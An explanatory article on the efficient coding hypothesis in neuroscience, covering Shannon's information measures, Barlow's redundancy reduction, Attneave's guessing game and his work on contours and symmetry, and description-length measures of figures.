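# The efficient coding hypothesis: redundancy, symmetry and compressed representation in brains and artificial networks

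## Information, redundancy and the path from eye to brain

The efficient coding hypothesis is a theory in neuroscience that the relay stations along a sensory pathway recode incoming signals to remove statistical redundancy while losing comparatively little information. The Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow stated it in nearly those words in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961). The psychologist Fred Attneave had published much the same idea in 1954, illustrating it with a game in which people guessed a hidden picture cell by cell. Both men took their vocabulary from the engineer Claude Shannon, whose *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) showed how the statistical structure of a message can be used to send it more efficiently. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow called Shannon's measures "a revelation".

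Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a nerve that used one fibre to transmit the brightness of each point would send mostly redundant information. A better code would send only what cannot be predicted from neighbouring points.

"Reducing redundancy" has at least three meanings, which researchers have not always distinguished. It can mean compression, which is sending the same message over fewer fibres or with fewer nerve impulses. It can mean decorrelation, which is removing the tendency of two signals to rise and fall together. Or it can mean independence, where knowing what some neurons are doing doesn't help in guessing what the others are doing. A code can achieve one of these without the others, so evidence for decorrelation may not support the claim about compression.

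### Entropy, capacity, redundancy and mutual information

Shannon's measures apply to an ensemble, meaning a set of possible messages together with their probabilities. A message of probability $p$ has a surprisal of $-\log_2 p$ bits. *Principles of perceptual representation*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, uses the example of a predator that an animal meets one time in a thousand. Meeting it is worth about 10 bits and not meeting it almost none, so the average is only about 0.01 bits. That average is the entropy of the ensemble:

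$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, because its tosses are easier to predict.

Channel capacity, $C$, is the greatest rate at which a channel can carry information under its physical limits. A wire that carries one binary digit per toss has a capacity of 1 bit per toss. Redundancy is the fraction of capacity that the message leaves unused:

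$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{information rate}}{C}$$

Sending each toss of the biased coin down that wire as a 1 or 0 therefore wastes 53 per cent of the wire's capacity. The sender could instead take the tosses in pairs and write 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends and recover every toss. The average length drops from 1 digit per toss to 0.645, and redundancy drops from 53 to 27 per cent. Longer blocks would bring the average closer to the minimum of 0.469, but the sender would have to wait for each block to fill. Barlow pointed out in 2001 that Shannon's theory allows such delays, but that they would be dangerous for an animal.

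The saving also depends on how biased the coin is. With a fair coin, the same code uses 1.125 digits per toss, more than the one digit needed without it. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) point out in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* that a code that is optimal for one ensemble need not be optimal for another, so any version of the hypothesis has to state which environment shaped the code. An animal has a harder problem than Shannon's engineer because it rarely knows the statistics of its surroundings completely, and they may change.

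Redundancy can also lie between signals. Take two nerve fibres, X and Y, each active in half of all time slots, with Y matching X nine times out of ten. Each fibre on its own has an entropy of 1 bit and looks perfectly efficient. Together they carry only 1.469 bits. The shortfall is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

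Here $H(X,Y)$ is the joint entropy of X and Y, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. In this case $I(X;Y)$ is 0.531 bits, or 27 per cent of the pair's two-bit capacity. Barlow called this kind of dependence hidden redundancy, in contrast to manifest redundancy, which appears in how often each element is active.

Replacing Y with a fibre D that is active only when X and Y differ removes the correlation. (A two-fibre example in Barlow's 1961 paper has an output that works the same way.) D is active one time in ten and is independent of X, and Y can be worked out from X and D. The average number of impulses per time slot falls from 1.0 to 0.6. There are still two fibres, so if capacity depends only on the number of fibres and time slots, redundancy is still 27 per cent, but it now lies in D's long silences. If one instead calculates capacity at the impulse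 rate in use, as Barlow did in 1961, redundancy falls to about 17 per cent. Whether this recoding reduces redundancy therefore depends on whether the nervous system is short of fibres and time slots or of impulses.

### Uncorrelated signals can still be redundant

Two signals are uncorrelated when the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Independence is a much stronger condition. It requires the joint probability of every combination to be the product of the separate probabilities:

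$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i)$$

A code whose elements satisfy this is a factorial code.

A small example shows the gap between the two. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $z = xy$. Each signal averages zero. The product $xz$ also averages zero, because $xz = x^2y = y$, and the same is true of $yz$ and $xy$. Every pair is therefore uncorrelated, and in fact independent. Yet any two of the signals determine the third. Only four of the eight possible combinations occur, so the three signals carry 2 bits out of a capacity of 3, and the remaining third is redundancy. The mutual information between $z$ and $x$ alone is zero, but between $z$ and the pair $(x, y)$ it is 1 bit.

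A physiologist who recorded three neurons like these and checked them two at a time would find no redundancy. Checking every joint pattern is rarely practical, because the number of patterns doubles with each neuron added. Ten neurons that are either active or silent form 45 pairs but have 1,024 possible joint patterns. Barlow conceded that finding every form of redundancy would require measuring the frequency of every possible message. This is a major reason so much of the experimental literature is about correlation.

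If signals jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions), removing their correlations makes them independent. Simoncelli and Olshausen show that this often fails for other data, where the decorrelated signals may need a further transformation, and finding it requires statistics beyond pairwise correlations.

### Impulses, receptive fields and noise

Neurons signal over a distance with impulses, brief electrical pulses of roughly constant size that travel along a fibre called the axon. In his 1961 paper, Barlow divided time into short slots, each holding one impulse or none, so that a nerve fibre's signal could be treated as a string of binary digits. He called this assumption too simple and unproved. There was already evidence that the number of impulses over a longer interval might matter instead, and many later studies treat the firing rate as a continuous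 quantity.

A neuron's receptive field is the part and pattern of the stimulus it responds to. In the retina, it often has a centre and a surround with opposite effects. For example, light on a small central patch may excite the cell, while light in the ring around the patch inhibits it. Under even illumination the two effects largely cancel, so the cell responds mainly where the centre differs from what one would predict from its neighbourhood. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) describes the standard model, in which each point of the image has a weight and the cell's response is the weighted sum, passed through a threshold. The weights an experimenter infers depend partly on the images used to measure them, because sensory cells adapt.

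Neural noise is variation in the response that does not come from the stimulus the animal needs to detect. Some of it comes from the light, because the number of photons landing on a receptor fluctuates. More arises when the receptor converts light into voltage, and in the membranes and junctions of later cells. Barlow deliberately left noise out of his first account, but the earlier example of linked fibres shows why it matters. Suppose X is now a flash that occurs half the time, and Y is a fibre that signals it incorrectly one time in ten. Y then carries 0.531 bits about the flash. A second fibre with its own independent errors raises the total to 0.742 bits, even though the two fibres are partly redundant. Some repetition is therefore worthwhile when signals are unreliable. This is one reason Virgili and Marre warn against equating efficient coding with decorrelation.

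### From the photoreceptors to the visual cortex

Most of the evidence on the hypothesis comes from vision, and people usually cite cell counts first. Light falls on the photoreceptors at the back of the eye. *Human photoreceptor topography* (1990) mapped eight retinas and found that the average human eye has 92 million rods, which work in dim light, and 4.6 million cones, which serve daylight and colour vision, for a total of about $10^8$ receptors. Their signals pass through intermediate cells in the retina to the ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. *Nerve fibre organisation in the human optic nerve and chiasm* (Pawar, Booth and colleagues, 2024) pooled 221 measurements and found a mean of 1.023 million fibres per nerve, with individual counts from around 400,000 to more than 1.5 million.

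The optic nerve probably does reduce capacity, but by far less than a hundredfold, even though there are a hundred receptors to each fibre. Most of those receptors are rods, which contribute little in daylight. *Topography of ganglion cells in human retina* (1990) reports only 2.9 to 7.5 cones per ganglion cell, depending on the eye, and far less convergence than that at the centre of gaze. Barlow added that photoreceptors are much slower than optic nerve fibres, and that only a small proportion of them are within their working range in moderate or bright light.

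Most of the fibres that serve conscious sight run to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain. It has roughly as many neurons as the retina has output fibres, and *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* gives a range of 1 to 4 million for higher mammals. The pathway continues to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain, which has far more neurons. Barlow put the number in human V1 at about $10^9$, fed by some two million fibres from the two eyes.

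Direct counts of the neurons in V1 do not agree very well. In *Correlated Size Variations in Human Visual Cortex* (1997), Andrews, Halpern and Purves measured V1 in both hemispheres of 14 brains and found an average volume of 10,770 cubic millimetres. A recent estimate of the density in humans, about 79,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, would put the number at 0.85 billion. The BioNumbers database entry *Average number of neurons in the primary visual cortex in one hemisphere* gives an older and much lower count of 140 million per hemisphere. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (2014), Miller, Balaram and colleagues obtained between 650 and 695 million for a single hemisphere in a chimpanzee, which makes the low human figure look doubtful, though this was only one animal of another species. On either human estimate, V1 has well over a hundred neurons for every fibre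 that leaves the eyes.

The optic nerve has far fewer fibres than the eye has receptors, so a code that saves fibres makes obvious sense there. But the cortex has no shortage of neurons, and if the hypothesis holds there at all, the code must save impulses or make neurons independent.

### Recoding and discarding

A pathway can also use fewer fibres by discarding information, so convergence in the retina is not necessarily redundancy reduction. Barlow insisted that redundancy reduction, in his sense, is reversible, meaning that the input can in principle be rebuilt from the output, as the tosses could be from the code for the biased coin. His example was a morning paper that does not mention last night's sunset, which readers can infer from their knowledge of how the world works.

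Selective coding permanently discards information. Recording only whether each pair of tosses included a tail keeps 0.70 of the original 0.94 bits and loses the other 0.24. Similarly, a ganglion cell that adds up the signals of many rods loses the information about which rod caught the photon. Real senses plainly use both selective and reversible coding, and Barlow accepted that nobody could fully reconstruct the stimulus from the nerve's signals. In Simoncelli and Olshausen's formulation, neurons should convey as much information as their resources allow, but the input need not be recoverable.

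Barlow argued that when one cell stops responding to steady light, other fibres in many cases still carry the steady component. He therefore objected to the common textbook description of such a cell as rejecting redundant information, since the retina has separated two kinds of signal and kept both. An experimenter recording from a single neuron cannot tell separation from loss without knowing what the rest of the nerve is doing.

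Simoncelli and Olshausen distinguish two main ways to test the hypothesis. Researchers can record neurons under natural stimulation and measure how redundant the responses are, or they can derive an optimal code from the statistics of natural signals and compare it with real receptive fields. Experiments on what people see and remember provide less direct evidence, because they measure behaviour, from which the code must be inferred. Researchers can also use artificial networks to study what a redundancy-reducing code would look like, whether or not any brain uses one.

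## Attneave's argument that regular and symmetrical figures carry little information

Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, wanted to show how much of a picture a person can predict from the rest of it. He borrowed his method from Shannon, who had studied the redundancy of printed English by having people guess a text letter by letter. Attneave's picture showed a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk, against a white wall. He divided it into 50 rows of 80 cells and made it the basis of a guessing game. The player starts at the lower left corner and works along each row, guessing the colour of each cell until the answer is right. The player records the colours on graph paper, so all the cells found so far stay in view.

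Someone guessing blindly among three colours would make one error per cell on average, or 4,000 in all. The six people who played made between 13 and 26. Using Shannon's formulas, Attneave estimated from their errors that the picture contained between 34 and 156 bits. If each cell could independently take any of the three colours, the picture would contain $4{,}000 \times \log_2 3$, or 6,340 bits. By this estimate, the picture is between 97.5 and 99.5 per cent redundant.

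Attneave's game used six players and one very simple picture, which is too little to establish how redundant ordinary scenes are. He offered it only as a demonstration and called it limited to "simple and somewhat contrived situations", though later researchers adapted it to photographs.

Attneave was more interested in where the errors fall. In the bottom row, a player soon learns that the next cell is always white and keeps guessing white until column 21, where the desk begins. After a few errors there, the player settles on brown, which is right to the end of the row. The next 19 rows are the same, and the player makes almost no errors in them. At row 21 the player expects brown to start at column 21 again, but is wrong because the desk has ended. Attneave concluded that information is concentrated along contours, where colour changes abruptly, and especially at the points where a contour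 changes direction most sharply. He conceded that the order of scanning exaggerates the difference between corners and straight edges. If many players started from different places and scanned in different directions, their errors would spread evenly along a straight edge.

The bottle's sloping shoulder appears on the grid as a staircase with 13 right angles. These cause far fewer errors than 13 isolated corners would, because the player notices the regular steps and extends them, going wrong only where they stop. At about the same time, the player notices that the right side of the bottle mirrors the left. The player can then predict the right side from the left and is unlikely to make any more errors there. Attneave wrote that symmetry "constitutes another form of redundancy."

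Attneave notes in a footnote that four of the six players guessed white at column 61 in the first row. They had assumed that the brown area would end as far from the right edge as it had begun from the left, but it ran all the way across. They expected symmetry before they had any evidence for it. That habit saves guesses only if the things people look at are usually symmetrical.

### Information along contours

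Attneave supported his point about corners with an experiment. He asked 80 people to represent each of 16 outline shapes with ten dots, and then to mark on the original outline the places the dots stood for. They largely agreed, and most of their marks fell where the outline bent most sharply. He also drew a sleeping cat by joining 38 points of sharp curvature with straight lines, and the result is easy to recognise.

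Attneave's cat is famous, but it is weak evidence. Feldman and Singh, in *Information along contours and object boundaries* (2005), repeat a story from the vision scientist Irving Biederman that Attneave drew the angular cat by eye while looking at his pet, without taking points from a smooth outline. Norman (2020) later did actually mark 45 points of maximal curvature on a photograph of a cat, and the cat was still recognisable when the points were joined with straight lines.

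Attneave never published the full results of the dot experiment, but others have repeated it. In *Information concentration along the boundary contours of naturally shaped solid objects* (2001), Norman, Phillips and Ross gave 12 observers the silhouettes of 12 sweet potatoes. On every silhouette, the most frequently chosen places were close to a maximum of curvature. In *Perceptual saliency of points along the contour of everyday objects* (2008), De Winter and Wagemans asked 161 students to mark the important points on outlines of 260 everyday objects and collected 205,438 marks. About 87 per cent of the marks were closer to a curvature extreme (the tip of a bulge or the bottom of a dent) than to an inflection (where the outline starts to bend the other way), even though inflections made up 40 per cent of these landmarks.

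The points people pick out as important may not be the ones they need for recognition. Kennedy and Domander reported in 1985 that people identified objects from fragments of outline better when the fragments lay between the extremes of curvature than when they lay at them. Norman and colleagues suggest that the choice of objects may explain this, since Kennedy and Domander used boxes, windows and other straight-edged objects. But *Identification of everyday objects on the basis of fragmented outline versions* (Panis, De Winter and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which people saw drawings for a tenth of a second with 65 per cent of the contour missing, and made more errors when the corners were missing than when the middles of the lines were. The evidence that people notice extremes of curvature is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they depend on them.

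Feldman and Singh turned Attneave's observation into a formula. Imagine walking along an outline in equal steps of length $\Delta s$, turning through some angle $\alpha$ at each step. They assume that a viewer expects the outline to carry straight on, with larger turns less and less likely, following a Gaussian distribution:

$$p(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\alpha^2/2\sigma^2}$$

In natural logarithms, whose unit is worth 1.44 bits, the surprisal of a turn is then

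$$u(\alpha) = \text{constant} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Feldman and Singh estimated $\sigma$ at about 60 degrees from experiments on how people join dots into smooth curves. With that value, a turn of 60 degrees carries 0.72 bits more than going straight on, and one of 120 degrees carries 2.89 bits more. Curvature, $\kappa$, is the amount of turning per unit of length, so $\alpha$ is roughly $\kappa\,\Delta s$ and surprisal rises with the square of curvature. The step $\Delta s$ is a fixed fraction of the outline's length, so enlarging the figure doesn't change the result.

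The outline of an object also has to close. Anyone who walks all the way round it turns through 360 degrees in total, so with $n$ steps the average turn is $2\pi/n$ radians towards the inside. Feldman and Singh moved the centre of the distribution to match:

$$u(\alpha) = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(\alpha - \frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^2$$

With 12 steps, the expected turn is 30 degrees inward. A convex corner that turns 60 degrees inward differs from this by 30 degrees, while a concave corner that turns 60 degrees outward differs by 90. The convex corner therefore carries 0.18 bits more than the minimum and the concave corner 1.62 bits more, whereas Attneave had treated the two kinds of corner alike.

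Experiments on this difference do not all agree. Singh and Feldman (2012), in *Principles of Contour Information*, cite several in which people detected changes to a shape more easily at concave parts than at convex ones. But De Winter and Wagemans found that how often people marked a point rose faster with curvature at convex points than at concave ones. That counts against any simple link between surprisal and what people consider important, but it doesn't refute the derivation, which concerns only what one would expect from an outline's earlier course.

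Lim and Leek (2012), in *Curvature and the visual perception of shape*, alleged "several fundamental errors" in Feldman and Singh's mathematics. Singh and Feldman replied that their critics' own version follows the same steps, with curvature in place of turning angle. Feldman and Singh do seem to have overstated one point in 2005, when they wrote that surprisal increases with curvature "regardless of the choice of distribution". They relied on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability any distribution can place far from its mean. This sets a minimum surprisal for large turns that rises with the size of the turn, but the surprisal itself need not rise. In their reply they claimed only the rising minimum for the general case. In drawings of boxes and windows, for example, right angles are common and bends of 20 degrees are rare, so the slight bend would be more surprising. Attneave's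 rule about corners therefore holds for outlines that mostly run straight or bend gently, but it could fail for others.

### The Gestalt laws as economical description

The Gestalt psychologists, a school that arose in Germany early in the twentieth century, had observed that people tend to group things that are close together, look alike, move together or continue one another in a smooth line. They held that people see the simplest organisation the stimulus allows. According to *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Feldman and colleagues, 2012), they could not define simplicity precisely or measure it, and dissatisfaction with this contributed to the school's decline in the 1950s and 1960s.

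Attneave proposed redundancy as the missing measure of what the Gestalt psychologists called a good figure. In his view, a good figure is one whose parts predict each other, and the Gestalt grouping laws list the conditions under which this happens. He argued that any system that handled redundant information efficiently would have to group its input in roughly this way. He thought the brain could not manage without such grouping because it could not keep a separate neuron for every possible state of the retina. If each of the retina's four million or more cones is either firing or silent, there are at least $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ such states.

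To work out what economical perception might involve, Attneave imagined an engineer who has to send pictures over an almost noiseless channel as economically as possible while still satisfying human viewers. He listed ten ways to do this. For an area of uniform colour, the engineer can send the colour and the boundary. For several identical shapes, the engineer can describe one and give the positions of the rest. If the shapes are only similar, the engineer can send a common skeleton with a correction for each.

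Another of Attneave's ten principles concerns points that lie in clusters. On a plane of 256 by 256 positions, each point takes 16 bits to locate, so eight points take 128 bits. Suppose they form two groups of four, each fitting inside a square of 16 by 16. The engineer can send the position of each square in 16 bits and then locate each point within its square using 8 bits, for a total of 96. Attneave thought this was why people group things that are close together.

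The last item on the list is about symmetrical patterns seen at an angle, whose image in the eye is not symmetrical. The engineer can describe the pattern as it would look from the front, leaving out the half that symmetry makes predictable, and add a description of the tilt. This shortens the full description only if the tilt takes fewer bits to describe than symmetry saves. Gestalt psychologists had already proposed that many objects have a preferred aspect, and Attneave gave a practical reason why they should.

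Attneave admitted that his list was incomplete, since there are as many kinds of redundancy as there are kinds of regularity. He also could not say where perception ends and reasoning begins. A player who predicts the right side of the bottle may see that it is symmetrical or may work it out, but would make the same number of errors either way, which limits what the guessing game can show about perception.

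Attneave then considered the opposite extreme, a figure with no redundancy. He had two airmen fill in a square of 140 by 140 cells from a table of random numbers, making each of the 19,600 cells black or white with equal probability. The square contains 19,600 bits, over a hundred times his highest estimate for the ink bottle, yet it looks uniform, and its left half seems much like its right. Attneave proposed that when people face far more information than they can take in, they average out the particulars, as a statistician does with random error, and keep a few general properties, such as the size of the cells and the proportion that are black. Similarly, a person looking at a cat sees that it is furry without seeing each hair.

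His engineer could therefore describe the square by telling the receiver to fill in cells of a certain size from any table of random numbers. The receiver would draw a different square, losing all 19,600 bits of the original, but viewers would probably accept it. Barlow required redundancy reduction to be reversible. The saving from symmetry meets that requirement because the missing half can be rebuilt exactly, but the saving from texture does not. Attneave listed both together, so his "economical description" is a broader idea than Barlow's redundancy reduction.

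### What a symmetrical grid costs

A grid of 6 by 6 cells, each either black or white, illustrates Attneave's point that symmetry reduces the information needed to specify a figure. There are $2^{36}$ possible grids, about 69 billion, and if all are equally likely it takes 36 bits to specify one. If the receiver already knows that the grid is mirror-symmetrical about its vertical midline, the sender can leave out the right half and send only the 18 cells on the left, which takes 18 bits.

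How much information a symmetrical figure carries depends on what the receiver knows. If a coin toss decides the colour of each cell, every grid has a probability of $2^{-36}$ and a surprisal of 36 bits, whether or not it is symmetrical. Symmetrical grids are rare only as a class, since they make up $2^{18}$ of the $2^{36}$ possible grids.

The sender could try to get the saving anyway by adding a marker: 0 followed by 18 cells for a symmetrical grid, and 1 followed by all 36 cells for any other. A symmetrical grid then costs 19 bits and every other grid 37. If a proportion $q$ of the grids are symmetrical, the average cost is

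$$19q + 37(1-q) = 37 - 18q$$

If coin tosses determine the grids, the proportion that are symmetrical, $q$, is one in 262,144, so the marker wastes a bit almost every time. The code uses fewer bits on average than plain transmission only when more than one grid in 18 is symmetrical. If half the grids are symmetrical, the average drops to 28 bits.

So symmetrical figures carry little information only where symmetry is common. Attneave partly recognised this near the end of his paper, where he wrote that how often people have met symmetrical objects may affect how soon they assume the bottle is symmetrical, and that the best choice of code depends on such frequencies. But he did not make his claim about symmetry conditional on symmetry being common, and he had no measurements of how common it is in what people see.

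The calculation can also be run in the other direction, from the figure to its cause. Suppose that a grid came either from coin tosses or from a process that makes only symmetrical grids, all equally often. The probability of a given symmetrical grid is $2^{-36}$ in the first case and $2^{-18}$ in the second, so

$$\frac{p(\text{grid} \mid \text{symmetrical process})}{p(\text{grid} \mid \text{chance})} = \frac{2^{-18}}{2^{-36}} = 2^{18} = 262{,}144$$

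Finding that the grid is symmetrical multiplies the odds that a symmetrical process produced it by this factor. If only one grid in a thousand comes from such a process, the odds go from 999 to 1 against to about 262 to 1 in favour. If only one in a million does, the odds still favour chance by nearly 4 to 1.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had given the same argument in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He wrote that people look for a cause behind something symmetrical because a regular cause is a more probable explanation of it than chance, not because they think a symmetrical event less possible than others. *Subjective randomness as statistical inference* (Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people's sense of randomness is, in general, a judgement about what kind of process produced the thing they are looking at.

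The exponent, 18, is also the number of bits that symmetry saves. Both come from the 18 pairs of matching cells, because the second cell of each pair is predictable if the grid is symmetrical and has only an even chance of matching if it isn't. Symmetry about a diagonal saves 15 bits, and the factor falls to 32,768, because the six cells on the diagonal have no partner and only 15 pairs remain. Symmetry is therefore strong evidence about its cause as well as a way to shorten the description, and the number of pairs measures both. The evidence is weaker if the observer did not have this regularity in mind beforehand, because someone who would have been equally struck by any of a thousand patterns has to divide the prior probability of a regular cause among all of them.

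### The information in a single figure

Shannon's entropy is defined for an ensemble, so we can't use it to measure the information in a drawing of a bottle without specifying which other drawings were possible and how probable each was. The psychologist Wendell Garner later built a theory of perception on this idea, proposing that people judge a pattern by the set they take it to come from. The alternative is to measure a single figure by the length of its shortest description. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each developed a precise version of this measure in the 1960s. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that the Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has a very short program, but for most strings even the shortest program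 is not much shorter than the string itself.

The two measures can differ greatly. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2008) points out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if printing each message would take a very long program. If the receiver knows that the picture will be either Attneave's random square or his ink bottle, one binary digit is enough to identify it. Kolmogorov thought probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he could not see how to apply them to the information in a novel.

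Measured by description length, a symmetrical grid is simple even if such grids are rare, because a program can store half of the grid and reflect it to print the rest. But the length also depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi show that changing the language changes the length by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string. That amount could easily exceed the 18 bits that symmetry saves in a grid of 36 cells, but it would hardly matter for a symmetrical version of Attneave's 140 by 140 square, where symmetry would save 9,800 bits.

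There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. If someone filled Attneave's square with the binary digits of $\pi$, a short program would print it exactly, but a viewer would presumably see the same featureless texture as before. Attneave allowed for such cases by counting a regularity as redundancy only "for an organism capable of abstracting the invariance".

If figures are drawn from an ensemble whose probabilities a computer can calculate, their expected description length is roughly the entropy of the ensemble. No code can shorten every string, and fewer than one string in $2^k$ can be shortened by more than $k$ bits. Fewer than one grid in 262,144 can therefore be shortened by more than 18 bits.

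Both measures have had followers in the study of perception. Wagemans and colleagues trace one line of work to Hochberg and McAlister, who proposed in 1953 that people see whichever interpretation takes the least information to specify. The rival view, which goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, is that people see whatever is most likely to have caused the image. Solomonoff connected the two by assigning higher probabilities to things with shorter descriptions. The simplest interpretation is then the most probable by construction, but these probabilities need not match how often things actually occur. The efficient coding hypothesis depends on the actual frequencies, since the code has to suit the animal's environment.

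Neither measure fully explains how people see regular figures. If the right half of a 6 by 6 grid copies the left half without reversing it, the grid has 18 free cells and saves 18 bits, just as a symmetrical grid does. Yet Wagemans and colleagues report that people generally detect mirror symmetry much more easily than repetition. Structural information theory, which the Dutch psychologist Emanuel Leeuwenberg began in the 1960s, accounts for this difference by counting relationships between parts instead of bits. In its present form, it counts one relationship for each matching pair in a symmetrical figure, but only one for each extra copy in a repeated figure, however many elements the copy contains. The symmetrical grid therefore scores 18 and the repeated grid 1. In 1955, Attneave himself studied memory instead of guessing, testing how well people could reproduce symmetrical and irregular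 patterns of dots.

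## Barlow's argument that sensory relays recode messages to save impulses

Attneave reasoned from what people see and can guess, while Barlow recorded from nerve cells and wanted to know what the relays along a sensory pathway are for. His 1961 paper opens by comparing this problem to studying a bird's wing. An anatomist could describe the wing's feathers, powerful muscles and lightness and still find it baffling without knowing that birds fly. Barlow thought physiologists were in much the same position with the senses, because they had some initial facts about the relays but needed ideas about what the relays do.

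Barlow had already presented his favoured idea in a talk in November 1958, which the National Physical Laboratory (1959) printed in the proceedings of its symposium on the mechanisation of thought processes. His 1961 paper presents it alongside two others. He called all three "orientating ideas" and thought the way to test them was to see whether they made sense of known facts and led to useful experiments. They are compatible, since one relay could do several jobs.

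### Passwords, filters and recoding

The first idea is that relays detect "passwords", patterns of stimulation that call for a particular response. A small moving object makes a frog turn, hop towards it and snap, while a large one moving overhead may make it dive under a stone. Barlow had recorded from cells in the frog's retina that respond both when light comes on and when it goes off. Small moving objects excite these cells most, so he suggested that they might detect "snapworthy" objects.

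The second idea is that relays are filters, and that other parts of the nervous system control their settings. Barlow borrowed from two early designs for machines that learn to recognise patterns, one of them Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium. In these designs, the early elements keep changing their properties until the machine recognises the pattern. Barlow compared this to natural selection and wondered whether the control fibres that run into sensory relays might do something similar.

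Barlow gave the most space to his third idea, redundancy reduction, in which a sensory relay keeps the incoming information and changes only its code. In the other two, passwords and filters, the relay discards most of that information.

He also argued that a physiologist without such ideas would miss the crucial observations, but his own experience shows that a hypothesis can also lead a physiologist to overlook them. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled that he had once checked whether cells in the frog's retina respond only to movement in the direction that the frog's eyes follow. They did not. Some cells seemed to prefer one direction, but it was usually not the one he had predicted, so he dropped the hypothesis and paid little attention to the cells. Another group reported direction-selective cells in the frog in 1959, but he was fully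 convinced only when he and a colleague found them in the rabbit.

### Capacity when impulses are limited

With noise left out and at most one impulse in each time slot, Barlow took three things to limit what a nerve can carry: the number of fibres, $F$, the number of slots per second, $R$, and the average number of impulses per second in each fibre, $I$. The capacity in bits per second is

$$C = F R\, h\!\left(\frac{I}{R}\right), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

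The ratio $I/R$ is the chance that a slot contains an impulse, and $h$ is the entropy of a coin with that bias. With 100 slots per second and 50 impulses per second, a fibre can carry 100 bits per second, or 2 bits per impulse. At 10 impulses per second, it can carry only 46.9 bits per second, but this is 4.7 bits per impulse.

Capacity is greatest when half the slots contain an impulse. Nerve fibres normally fire less often than that, so lowering the impulse rate lowers their capacity. If the nerve still carries the same information, less of its capacity is wasted and redundancy falls. Barlow's hypothesis is that a relay uses whichever possible code needs the fewest impulses on average. Common inputs then produce outputs with few impulses, while a rare input may need more impulses in the output than it did in the input.

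The prediction that relays save impulses follows directly from this definition of capacity. Barlow treated the impulse rate as the only limit that a relay could vary. If he had left the impulse rate free and let the number of fibres vary, the same hypothesis would have favoured a few fibres that each fire in half their slots, which is nearly the opposite prediction. He did not claim to have evidence for his choice, and said that he had deliberately allowed nerves too much capacity because it was safer to start by assuming that the nervous system is efficient.

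### The two-fibre recoder

Barlow and a colleague, P. E. K. Donaldson, had devised the smallest possible example. Two fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two others, X and Y, leave it. In any time slot there are four possible inputs and four possible outputs, so there are $4! = 24$ ways to match them without losing information. The rule gives the most common input the output with no impulses and the rarest input the output with two. Only 2 of the 24 codes follow this rule, and they differ only in which of the other two inputs is sent on X and which on Y.

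Barlow considered the case where both inputs are infrequent and B almost never fires without A. He gave no probabilities, but these fit his description:

| Input | Probability | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A alone | 0.12 | 1 | X alone | 1 |
| A and B | 0.07 | 2 | Y alone | 1 |
| B alone | 0.01 | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The average number of impulses per slot falls from 0.27 to 0.21 because the fairly common input in the third row now takes one impulse instead of two. The input in the fourth row now takes an extra impulse, but it occurs only one time in a hundred.

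The four inputs have an entropy of 0.96 bits, and so do the outputs, because the code is reversible. Before recoding, the chance of an impulse in a slot averages 0.135 across the two fibres, so the capacity is $2h(0.135)$, or 1.14 bits per slot, and redundancy is 16 per cent. Recoding lowers the average chance to 0.105 and the capacity to 0.97 bits per slot, which reduces redundancy to 1 per cent.

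Y fires exactly when B does. X fires when exactly one of A and B fires. A physiologist who tested A and B one at a time would find that X responds to each, and would not guess that it is silent when they fire together. Barlow concluded that, in general, a code that reduces redundancy may produce neurons whose responses make no sense in terms of any single input.

The rule becomes harder to apply as the number of fibres grows. Three fibres have 8 possible states and 40,320 reversible codes, and five fibres have more than $10^{35}$ codes. Barlow supposed that heredity, chance and the difficulty of wiring certain codes would rule out most of them, and that the recoding could happen in stages. Small groups of neighbouring fibres would first remove their own redundancy, and later stages would deal with more complex forms of redundancy. He gave no procedure for neurons to find the code, and algorithms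 for doing so came decades later.

### A code that stores what usually happens

To choose a code by this rule, the nervous system needs information about which inputs are common. The code therefore reflects the animal's past surroundings, and Barlow connected this with the psychologist Kenneth Craik's proposal that the brain contains a working model of the world. He compared the code to a photographic negative made from a long exposure of a scene. The negative records the scene, but when someone looks at the scene through it, it cancels whatever has stayed the same, leaving a uniform grey against which changes stand out as lighter or darker.

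The two-fibre code records only the order of the probabilities, so it would be the same whether B alone occurred once in a hundred slots, once in a million or never.

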